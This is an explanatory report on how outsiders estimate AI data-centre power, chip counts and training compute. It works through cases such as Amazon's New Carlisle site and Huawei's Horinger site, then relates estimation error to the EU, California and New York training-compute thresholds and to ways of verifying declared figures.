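Researchers find data centres through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's team searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and recognised them by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

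Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image. Cooling units with large fans stand around the building or on its roof, backup generators form a row beside it, and there is an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most useful for estimating power, because their number and size limit how much heat the site can remove. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

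IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power capacity, whereas ordinary PUE compares energy used over a period. Peak PUE is usually a little higher because cooling takes more power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better information. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025.

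One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual rule.

Epoch AI found only two other sites where it could check its estimates directly against a known cooling capacity, and the estimates almost matched at both. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118% of that value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the team had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the prediction. Epoch AI expects 80% of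 its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 megawatts.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's team mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, so the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for one building. They realised a building of that size could not use that much power.

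Permits provide a partly independent estimate of a site's power capacity. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, but some install much less, and this is becoming more common at the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which may change. The substation's capacity gives another rough estimate, since it limits how much power the grid can deliver.

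Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the team settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends the same kind of cross-checking, using satellite images to check permits and company statements. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the recommendation is not independent evidence for the method.

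### New Carlisle

Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is difficult to assess with this method because the buildings are cooled with outside air and have no large external cooling units. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and press reports. Amazon owns the chips, mainly Trainium2, and Anthropic uses them.

Epoch AI has published two similar numbers for the site that measure different things. Its explanation of how it counts chips gives about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A summary of its research gives roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and a cost of $35 billion. If both figures were for the same date, a Trainium2 would be about as fast as an H100, but Epoch AI rates it at only about two-thirds as fast.

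The site's construction history explains the difference. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates as more buildings started running, with facility power calculated at a peak PUE of 1.2.

| Estimate from | Buildings running | IT power | Facility power | H100e | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 478 MW | 300,000 | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 751 MW | 471,000 | $23.7 billion |
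| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | 686,000 | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |

The count of 714,000 chips is for December 2025. At 1.5 Trainium2 per H100e, they equal 476,000 H100e, which matches the table's 471,000 apart from rounding. The summary's figures for computing power, facility power and cost match those for March 2026, when the site would have held just over a million Trainium2 chips. Reading the 714,000 as H100e would overestimate the site's computing power in December by 50%.

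The same figures show how to convert power into chips:

chips = facility power ÷ (PUE × power per chip, including its share of the server)

Epoch AI lists the Trainium2's TDP as 500 watts. It multiplies this by 1.74 to include the chip's share of the server's processors, network equipment and other hardware, which gives 870 watts of IT power per chip. With 751 megawatts of facility power and a PUE of 1.2, the site could hold about 719,000 chips, within 1% of Epoch AI's figure of 714,000.

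That agreement shows only that Epoch AI's figures are consistent with each other. A statement from Amazon is a better check. In October 2025, the head of AWS said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, when Epoch AI believed seven buildings were operating. The formula gives about 457,000 chips for those buildings, or 9% fewer. The factor of 1.74 could account for the difference, since it comes from the design of an Nvidia server. If Amazon's servers needed only 1.6 times the chips' TDP, the seven buildings could hold about 498,000.

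Outside reporting also gives some support to Epoch AI's projection of the site's total power. Epoch AI projects that 32 buildings will have 1,925 megawatts of IT power in 2028, or 2.3 gigawatts of facility power. Weise and Metz reported in *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* that Amazon planned around 30 buildings using 2.2 gigawatts.

The dates are less certain. For the two newest buildings, Epoch AI assumed that a building starts running five months after its roof is complete, then added four months because other equipment was unfinished. Neither building was ready in Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image, from June 2026, so the October total includes 127 megawatts that no outside observer had confirmed.

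Those two buildings also seem to contain a different chip. The first 16 buildings have about 750 H100e per megawatt of IT power, but the last two add about 1,040 per megawatt. That is almost exactly the ratio Epoch AI uses for the buildings planned for 2028, which it expects to hold Trainium3. Epoch AI's page describes the site's chips as Trainium2, but the October total makes sense only if the newest buildings have more efficient chips. Dividing that total by the speed of a Trainium2 would therefore overestimate the number of chips.

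### When the chip type is unknown

Amazon confirmed which chip it was using at New Carlisle. Without that confirmation, the site's power would have been consistent with a wide range of compute estimates. The table shows what the site's 626 megawatts of IT power in December 2025 could have supported with different custom accelerators. It uses Epoch AI's TDPs and speed ratings and the same factor of 1.74.

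| Chip | TDP | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 950,000 | 880,000 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 960 W | 370,000 | 870,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 720,000 | 470,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | 510,000 | 390,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | 540 W | 670,000 | 310,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 W | 900,000 | 300,000 |

The highest total is almost three times the lowest. This uncertainty is much larger than the factor of 1.4 for a typical power estimate, so better satellite images would not help much if a site's chips are unknown.

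Knowing the owner rules out many possibilities. If the site belonged to Google, it would probably hold TPUs, and a recent site would hold mostly the v6e and Ironwood. These two chips provide almost the same computing power per watt, so the analyst could estimate the site's total computing power well without knowing the mix. The number of chips would still be uncertain by a factor of 2.5. If the site was old enough to contain many v5p chips, its computing power would be uncertain too.

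Epoch AI uses its estimates of chip ownership to guess which chips a data centre uses, assuming that chips start running about three months after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of v6e and Ironwood. This method risks circular reasoning because some of the ownership estimates rely on information about data centres, but Epoch AI says it uses only the ones that don't.

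The PUE matters much less. If an analyst assumed 1.4 for a site whose true value was 1.2, they would underestimate the number of chips by 14%.

Ownership of a site may be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese data centre whose chips may belong to ByteDance. Epoch AI assumes the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C and estimates 123,000 H100e from 221 megawatts of IT power. If the chips were H100s, the same formula would give about 181,000. The users can be just as hard to identify, because cloud companies' contracts with AI developers are often secret and several customers may share a building.

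### Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works in a country where outsiders find fewer public documents. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had three AI buildings in operation by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

The buildings have visible cooling towers, so Epoch AI could apply its cooling model. It also used the towers to judge when each building started running. Coloured artefacts in the satellite images showed that some of the fans were turning. In March 2026, condensed vapour above the towers suggested that Building 1 was still running. Building 4 had towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI counted it as operational only in May, when fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

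Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports a power capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, including one that was not yet running. This is probably facility power, since Epoch AI's figures for the same buildings add up to 216 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI compared the 286 megawatts with the ratings of a substation (304 megawatts, 6% higher) and backup generators (230 megawatts, 20% lower), which is reasonable agreement for equipment that serves different purposes.

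The computing estimate depends on Huawei's chip sales and the time between sale and installation. Xataka puts the result at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. With the factor of 1.74, those chips would need about 134 megawatts, well below the 170 available. Most of the gap comes from Epoch AI's assumption that each building uses 76% of its capacity, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger development area. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

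Occupancy deserves more attention than it usually gets. Satellite images can show roughly how many chips a building could cool, but not whether the owner has installed them. An area's average occupancy may also be a poor guide to a new building owned by the chipmaker. Huawei could have better access to Ascend chips than its neighbours, or it could be selling them to customers first.

A report by Ben Cottier on 6 November 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives Colossus 2 about 946 megawatts of IT power, so Horinger has 18% as much. Horinger's share of computing capacity is lower than its share of power because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt and because the estimate assumes some racks are empty. If every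 rack were full, Horinger would have about 9% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

New Carlisle is the world's largest data centre by IT power, but the 7% ratio implies that Colossus 2 is the largest by computing capacity, with about 1.2 million H100e, some 40% more than New Carlisle. The two sites would therefore rank differently under a limit set in megawatts than under one set in operations per second.

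Chinese official figures are hard to compare with Epoch AI's. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the Horinger area, with 62 data centre projects at various stages, has 146,000 petaflops of AI computing power, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site alone is equivalent to 160,000 petaflops at 8 bits, more than the official total for the whole area. The two figures could still agree if the officials counted 16-bit operations, since Huawei's site would then have about 80,000 petaflops, or 55% of the total. The ABC Color report does not give the number format, so the official figure cannot be used to check the estimate.

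### From chip counts to electricity

The calculation also works in reverse, from the number of chips and their TDP to the power they need. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e, with the chips alone drawing over 10 gigawatts.

The TDPs in Epoch AI's data from that month add up to about 11.8 gigawatts, or 11.3 after its later correction for Trainium2. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' TDP by 2.5 to include servers, networks, cooling and power distribution, which brings the corrected total to about 28 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 gigawatts.

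The factor of 2.5 is a little higher than those Epoch AI uses for individual sites, where server overhead and PUE together multiply a custom chip's TDP by 2.1 for a large cloud company and 2.4 for other operators. Using 2.1 for all the chips would reduce the 28 gigawatts to about 24. The published figure of "over 10 GW" can therefore correspond to a demand on the grid more than twice as large, and a reader who missed the words about overheads could make a larger error than any made in counting chips.

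Epoch AI's most recent estimate of the world total is less precise, putting AI computing at tens of gigawatts as of mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Its data on individual sites allow a rough check. The 99 data centres it tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. If they hold 46% of the world's AI computing power and the other sites are equally efficient, the world total would be about 44 gigawatts of facility power. The uncertainty in the 46% alone gives a range of 26 to 68 gigawatts. Older chips need more power for the same computing capacity, so the total would be higher if the untracked sites have more of them.

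All of these totals describe capacity, the power that chips or sites could draw at full load. Epoch AI estimates that, because of idle time and maintenance, the sites it tracks use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. For all 99 sites, that means an average of 12 to 16 gigawatts, or roughly 107 to 143 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 179 terawatt-hours at full capacity.

The range of 60 to 80% may not hold everywhere. Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centres used their GPUs less than 30% of the time on average, according to local press reports cited by ABC Color. Idle accelerators still draw power, so the centres' power use would not have fallen as low, but an average based mostly on American sites could be too high for China.

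Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that data centres consume around 1.5% of the world's electricity. This figure covers a year's energy use by data centres of every kind, so it cannot be compared directly with the power capacity of AI chips.

The difference also matters when estimating computing power from an electricity bill. Suppose a site like New Carlisle in December 2025, with 751 megawatts of facility power, ran at 70% of capacity. It would use about 4.6 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of 526 megawatts. An analyst who treated that average as the site's capacity would estimate about 504,000 Trainium2 chips, 30% fewer than the site has. If the site ever ran near full load, its highest hourly reading would give a better estimate than the yearly total.

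Peak PUE is suited to estimating how many chips a site can support, and average PUE to estimating how much energy the site uses. For example, using a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of Google's average of 1.09 would overstate the energy used for a year of Google's computing by 10%.

### Google's own measurements

Data centre operators can directly measure the energy use that outsiders have to infer. In August 2025 Google published a study of the energy its Gemini assistant used to answer text prompts, most of it on TPUs. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. The accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours of this, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle reserve machines 0.02, and cooling and other data centre overhead 0.02.

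These boundaries are wider than in many estimates, which count only the accelerators while they are working. Google's total is 1.7 times the accelerators' share, so an outsider who measured only the accelerators would have missed about 40% of the energy. The study left out model training, networks outside Google's data centres and users' devices. Its figure is for text only and does not cover images, video or long agent tasks.

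Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, argued that Google's accompanying figure for water was misleading because it omitted the water that power stations use. Google's choice to report the median energy per prompt is a bigger problem for estimating total energy. If nine prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 10, the median is 0.2 watt-hours but the average is about 1.2. Google said it used the median because a few unusually demanding prompts can distort the average. That is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but total energy includes the demanding prompts, and Google did not publish the average or the number of prompts.

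Epoch AI roughly estimates that an average American household, which uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day, would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to increase its electricity use by 1%. That implies up to 0.7 watt-hours per message, about three times Google's median.

Neither figure helps much in estimating how many chips Google has. If Gemini answered a billion text prompts a day at an average of 0.24 watt-hours each, it would need only 10 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's data, the TPUs that Google received between January and early November 2025 have a combined TDP of about 950 megawatts. Even if the average prompt used ten times the median energy, these prompts would account for only a small part of the power the chips can draw.

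Energy per prompt also goes out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, through changes to its models and software, better hardware, and fuller use of its machines. An analyst who divided Google's electricity use by last year's energy per prompt could get the number of prompts badly wrong.

Google's life-cycle study of TPUs, also from 2025, comes closer to measuring the chips themselves. It covered five models and added up the emissions from making and running them. Electricity use accounted for more than 70% of lifetime emissions. Google expressed the result as carbon emissions per useful operation, which fell by about two-thirds between its fourth-generation chips and the v6e.

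The study counts operations that the chips actually performed, so it doesn't have to assume that they run at peak speed. But an outsider can't easily work out a chip's power from its carbon emissions. Besides the chip's design, emissions per operation depend on how the electricity was generated and how busy the chips were, and the outsider would need Google's figures for both.

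## What estimation errors do to compute totals and legal thresholds

Several laws on advanced AI models apply only above a set number of training operations. An outsider who wants to know whether a model has passed that number must multiply four estimates:

training operations = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 Trainium2 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 667 trillion operations per second, so the cluster would perform 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed. At 10% utilisation the total is 5.2 × 10²⁵, and at 40% it is 2.1 × 10²⁶. California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, which this run would reach at about 19% utilisation.

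The developer can calculate its utilisation from its own logs, but an outsider has to guess. Developers have reported 30 to 46% for a few large runs on other chips, and utilisation could be much lower on a chip with immature software.

The number format adds another uncertainty. Trainium2's 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak, so a run at 40% of the 8-bit peak would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

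### How the errors combine

The number of chips may be uncertain too. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 fleet was about 1.8 times too high. The table shows the effect of an error that large, in either direction, on an estimate of 100,000 chips.

| Actual number of chips | 10% utilisation | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55,600 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
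| 100,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 180,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |

The highest total is 13 times the lowest, but the corners of the table are unlikely if the two errors are independent. An analyst who overestimates the number of chips is then no more likely to overestimate utilisation as well. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, independent errors combine through their logarithms:

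combined factor = exp √((ln a)² + (ln b)²)

Here a and b are the factors by which the two inputs could be wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates utilisation at 20% and is 90% sure of each input to within a factor, 2 for utilisation and 1.8 for the chip count. The combined factor is about 2.5, compared with 3.6 if both errors were at their limits in the same direction. The 90% range for the total therefore runs from about 4 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁶.

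The larger error accounts for most of the combined error. Knowing the exact number of chips would reduce the combined factor only from 2.5 to 2, so a better estimate of utilisation would help more than a better chip count.

With a combined uncertainty factor of 2.5, the analyst can be 95% sure that a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations only if the central estimate is above 2.5 × 10²⁶, and equally sure that it stayed below only if the estimate is under 4 × 10²⁵. Between those values, the analyst can't be 95% sure either way. The same uncertainty doesn't change the result for the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, because even the lowest total in the table is almost three times that.

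Errors are often not independent. An analyst who estimates a site's computing power from its electricity supply relies on the assumed chip type for both the power draw and the speed of each chip. The two errors nearly cancel if the analyst confuses Google's TPU v6e with Ironwood, but compound if the analyst mistakes the older v5p for the v6e.

Shared errors matter even more in national or world totals. Suppose an analyst adds up 25 equally large data centres, and each estimate is typically off by 25%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is typically off by only 5%. But if the analyst also used the same server-overhead factor for every site, and that factor was typically off by 10%, the total would typically be off by about 11%. With 100 sites it would still be off by about 10%, because adding sites doesn't reduce a shared error.

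Growth rates are less sensitive to this problem. If an analyst overestimates every year's total by the same 10%, the growth rate is still correct. An unreliable estimate of total compute can therefore still be useful for tracking how fast compute is growing.

### Thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

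California's threshold is ten times as high. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law applies to anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

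New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a test of whether the computing cost more than $100 million. Lawmakers have since adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended law in March 2026.

| Law | Threshold | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
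| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | All computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original training run and later material modifications | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original training run and later training | Takes effect January 2027 |

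In all three places, developers count their own operations. The state definitions do not prescribe a method or an error margin, but the European Commission (2025) addresses both in an annex to its guidelines. Developers may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and record their assumptions. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. A 30% margin is still far narrower than that of the outside estimate in the Trainium2 example.

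The annex describes two methods. One is the hardware formula above. The other uses the design of the model, and for some large language models that use all their weights for every token it reduces to:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. This method needs no information about the chips, so an outsider can use it whenever a developer publishes the number of weights and the number of training tokens. The token count must include repetition. Another of the Commission's examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so counting them only once would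 give a total 164 times too low.

Without those numbers, the Commission had to assume a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation for an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs, which gives 1.08 × 10²³ operations. The Commission uses 10²³ as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 8.6 × 10²², below that threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ and another 126 that might be, so outside researchers were unsure about more than a third of these models.

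Developers that mix custom chips face a smaller problem with the hardware formula. The Commission allows them to average the peak throughput over the chips they use. Suppose a developer uses 60,000 Trainium2 chips at 20% utilisation and 40,000 Ironwood chips at 45%, both in 16-bit arithmetic. The average peak is 1,323 trillion operations per second and the average utilisation is 30%, but multiplying these averages gives a total 20% too low, because the faster chips also had higher utilisation. The developer can avoid the error by calculating the compute for each chip type separately and adding the results.

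### What the law counts

Even a perfect estimate of a cluster's output would not give an outsider the legal total, because the European Commission excludes evaluations, failed experiments and research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. This work uses the chips just as heavily, so counting everything a cluster did would overstate the total.

The Commission also excludes operations that the software repeats to save memory, so MFU is the right measure of utilisation. For Google's PaLM model, using the utilisation figure that includes repeated operations would overstate the compute total by about a quarter.

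Synthetic data can raise the total. Under the EU's rules, if a developer generates training text with a model and keeps the text private, the operations used to generate it count, including those for text the developer discarded. Suppose a model the same size as the one being trained generates ten samples for every one kept. Generation takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 20 for each token kept, while training on that token takes six. Counting generation would make the total for this data more than four times as large. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals in the EU and California.

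When a developer uses distillation, training one model to imitate another, the Commission does not count the computing that trained the imitated model. But a developer that starts from another model's weights must include the operations that produced them. Two models of similar ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Unlike TPP, all three laws count each operation once, whatever its number format. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training does not reduce the legal total, because the model still needs the same multiplications and additions.

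Operation limits can also go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models could soon pass the European limit, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes. If a limit rises, different models will be in dispute, but the zone of uncertainty around the limit will be just as wide in proportion.

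### How many tokens the world's chips could serve

To estimate inference output, an outsider needs to know the workload as well as the chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs could have produced at the end of 2025. These GPUs, about 3.4 million in total, had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate leaves out all custom accelerators.

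Epoch AI assumed that every GPU ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, in racks of 72. For most of the explanation it used requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It then applied the roofline idea to the whole rack. For a group of B users on GB200s, the times in milliseconds are:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B

The 869 milliseconds is mostly the time needed to read all the weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens. Operators can overlap arithmetic for one group's prompts with memory traffic for another group's answers, so the longer of the two times limits throughput. With 100 users, memory traffic takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. At 869 users, the two times are equal and output reaches about 667,000 tokens per second, which adding more users does not increase.

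After refining this calculation, Epoch AI put the theoretical limit at about 640,000 tokens per second for each GB200 rack. To measure how far real systems fall short, it compared the calculation with 111 InferenceX runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. The calculation fit those runs best when it assumed 65% of peak arithmetic throughput, 30% of peak memory bandwidth and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time GPUs spend exchanging data, which the calculation did not model separately. These corrections reduced the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second.

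The table gives the results for all the racks. The last column, which adds the input tokens, is calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The same chips produce 40 times as many output tokens with short requests as with long ones. If input tokens are counted too, the difference is less than threefold. A claim about how many tokens a country's chips could serve therefore means little unless it specifies the request length and which tokens are counted.

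Calibration is the weakest part of the estimate. A footnote to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* reports that the uncorrected model overestimated measured speeds by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in runs with higher throughput, so the correction for a full 72-GPU rack is much less than fivefold. But even the largest of those runs used a substantially smaller system. If the fivefold error applied to full racks, the highest result would fall from 20 billion to about 6 billion.

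Token output also depends on the model. Epoch AI guesses from prices that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the same hardware would probably serve fewer tokens from the most capable models than from Kimi K2.6. Speculative decoding raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but only for operators that use it.

For long requests, all the world's chips could probably serve fewer than 50 billion tokens per second, the figure obtained by dividing 20 billion by 40%. That calculation assumes that a TPU or a Trainium chip produces as many tokens for its rated speed as a GB300. In Epoch AI's own later index, however, most custom accelerators account for a much smaller share of capacity for AI agents than of peak throughput.

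Epoch AI used its estimate to examine whether demand would outgrow supply. It put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold a year. The chips could meet five times the highest estimate of demand with short requests, but only an eighth of it with the longest requests. Whether there was a shortage at the end of 2025 therefore depends more on the length of requests than on the number of chips.

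### Should each architecture have its own measure?

Farhan Shafiq, a chip engineer, and Katherine Biewer, a compute governance researcher, argued in 2026 that because of problems like these, compute should be tracked with a separate model for each kind of chip instead of a single trend line. They support this with three claims about peak figures, operations and trends.

A peak performance figure is an upper limit. By one estimate, well-tuned workloads usually reach 35 to 50% of the peak and others as little as 10 to 20%, and published measurements support this. An operator can also gain capacity without buying anything. If the developer in the Trainium2 example improved its software enough to raise utilisation from 20% to 40%, the cluster's useful output would double, but a register of chips would show no change.

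But a government that wants to know the most a cluster could do needs an upper limit, and adjusting for a guess at the owner's present utilisation could make the estimate too low. Legal thresholds apply to the operations a developer actually used, so the claim weakens outsiders' estimates of that number but is not an objection to the thresholds themselves.

They also claim that an operation on one chip is not the same unit of work as an operation on another. Their example is FuriosaAI's chip, which works directly on tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions) instead of breaking them into matrices. They argue that each operation on such a chip does more computation for each piece of data.

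The tensor chip example is less convincing, because multiplying two tensors takes the same number of multiplications and additions whether or not the chip first rearranges them as matrices. The tensor chip may move less data, which would appear as higher utilisation or lower energy use. The claim is stronger for number formats, because a 4-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one. It is strongest for memory, because a total of the world's HBM bandwidth would leave out chips such as Groq's.

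One researcher who replied to Shafiq and Biewer agreed that the operation is a poor unit but wanted one better universal measure instead of many separate ones. He proposed measuring how much uncertainty about the result each calculation removes, so an operation that always gives the same answer would count as no work. A chip could have a fixed maximum on this scale, but the work it did would depend on the data, which outsiders rarely see.

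Shafiq and Biewer also expect trends fitted to GPUs to fail as designs diversify. A chip that calculates inside or beside its memory might need much less power, and a forecast based on the efficiency of Nvidia's chips would then underestimate how much computing a given power supply could support. They expect AI tools to speed up chip design. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has said that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process once took eight people about ten months and now takes one GPU one night. But that is only one step in designing a chip, and faster design does not add factory capacity.

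The simple trend has held up well so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million H100e. Counting from the end of 2024, that gives 22 or 23 million at the end of 2025 and 34 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimates for those dates are about 20 million and 32 million. However, the forecast and the estimates both use peak throughput, so their agreement does not show that useful capacity grew at the same rate. Capacity for running agents grew much faster than 8-bit throughput in the year to mid-2026, mostly because of a new generation of ordinary GPUs. A trend in peak throughput can therefore mislead even without a new kind of chip.

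Shafiq and Biewer themselves expect GPU-based designs to remain dominant until about 2028, and estimation errors to be larger after that. Their alternative is to record what limits each architecture's design, manufacturing and use. Cerebras, for example, depends on a special TSMC process for joining the parts of a wafer, and Groq depends on fitting large models into very little memory per chip. This could improve forecasts, but when they proposed it they had not published a detailed, testable method. It would also need the information that is hardest to get for custom accelerators, including utilisation, software quality and production limits.

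### The case for simple ratings

A rating such as TPP has practical advantages over a detailed model. An exporter can calculate it from a data sheet in a minute, before selling any chips, and a customs officer can repeat the calculation. Companies could dispute any of the dozens of assumptions in a detailed model, and the result might change whenever a programmer improved the chip's software.

Ratings are hard to dispute only when the manufacturer publishes the specifications. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has three public ratings, which fall on both sides of an American export limit. A model built for that chip would not help, because it would need the missing peak throughput figure and many others.

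Simple ratings are also adequate for estimating the world total for now, because most AI computing power comes from GPUs and similar chips. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's GPUs provide more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium make up much of the rest, and Shafiq and Biewer class both as close relatives of the GPU. Epoch AI believes that all the chips it leaves out, including those of Cerebras and Groq, provide less than 10%. Even if these chips were twice as useful as their ratings suggest, correcting their ratings would add less than 10% to the world total, far less than the uncertainty about utilisation.

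Hardware from Groq or Cerebras could be a small share of the world's compute but a large share of one company's. If a developer served most of its users on such hardware, a rating designed for GPUs could give a badly wrong estimate of how many users it could serve, so a separate model would be worth the effort. For an export rule that must cover thousands of shipments, the simple rating is easier to defend, and officials can add a criterion when they find a gap, as they did with memory bandwidth after the H20.

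## How a declared figure could be verified

The owner of a custom accelerator knows most of the figures that outsiders struggle to estimate. A law or treaty could require owners to declare those figures, giving inspectors specific claims to test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two parts: checking that the declared computing took place and followed the rules, and checking that the owner left nothing out, either on known clusters or at hidden sites. An owner can cheat if any one check is weak, so even a very accurate power meter is of little use if nobody has counted the chips.

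| Declared figure | Main check | Access needed | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Inventory, random inspections, production records | Data centres, warehouses, chip factories | Inspections possible now, with nuclear precedents |
| Speed | A timed run, plus an upper limit worked out from the hardware | The chip, its software, samples to take apart | Timed tests for GPUs; upper limit only proposed |
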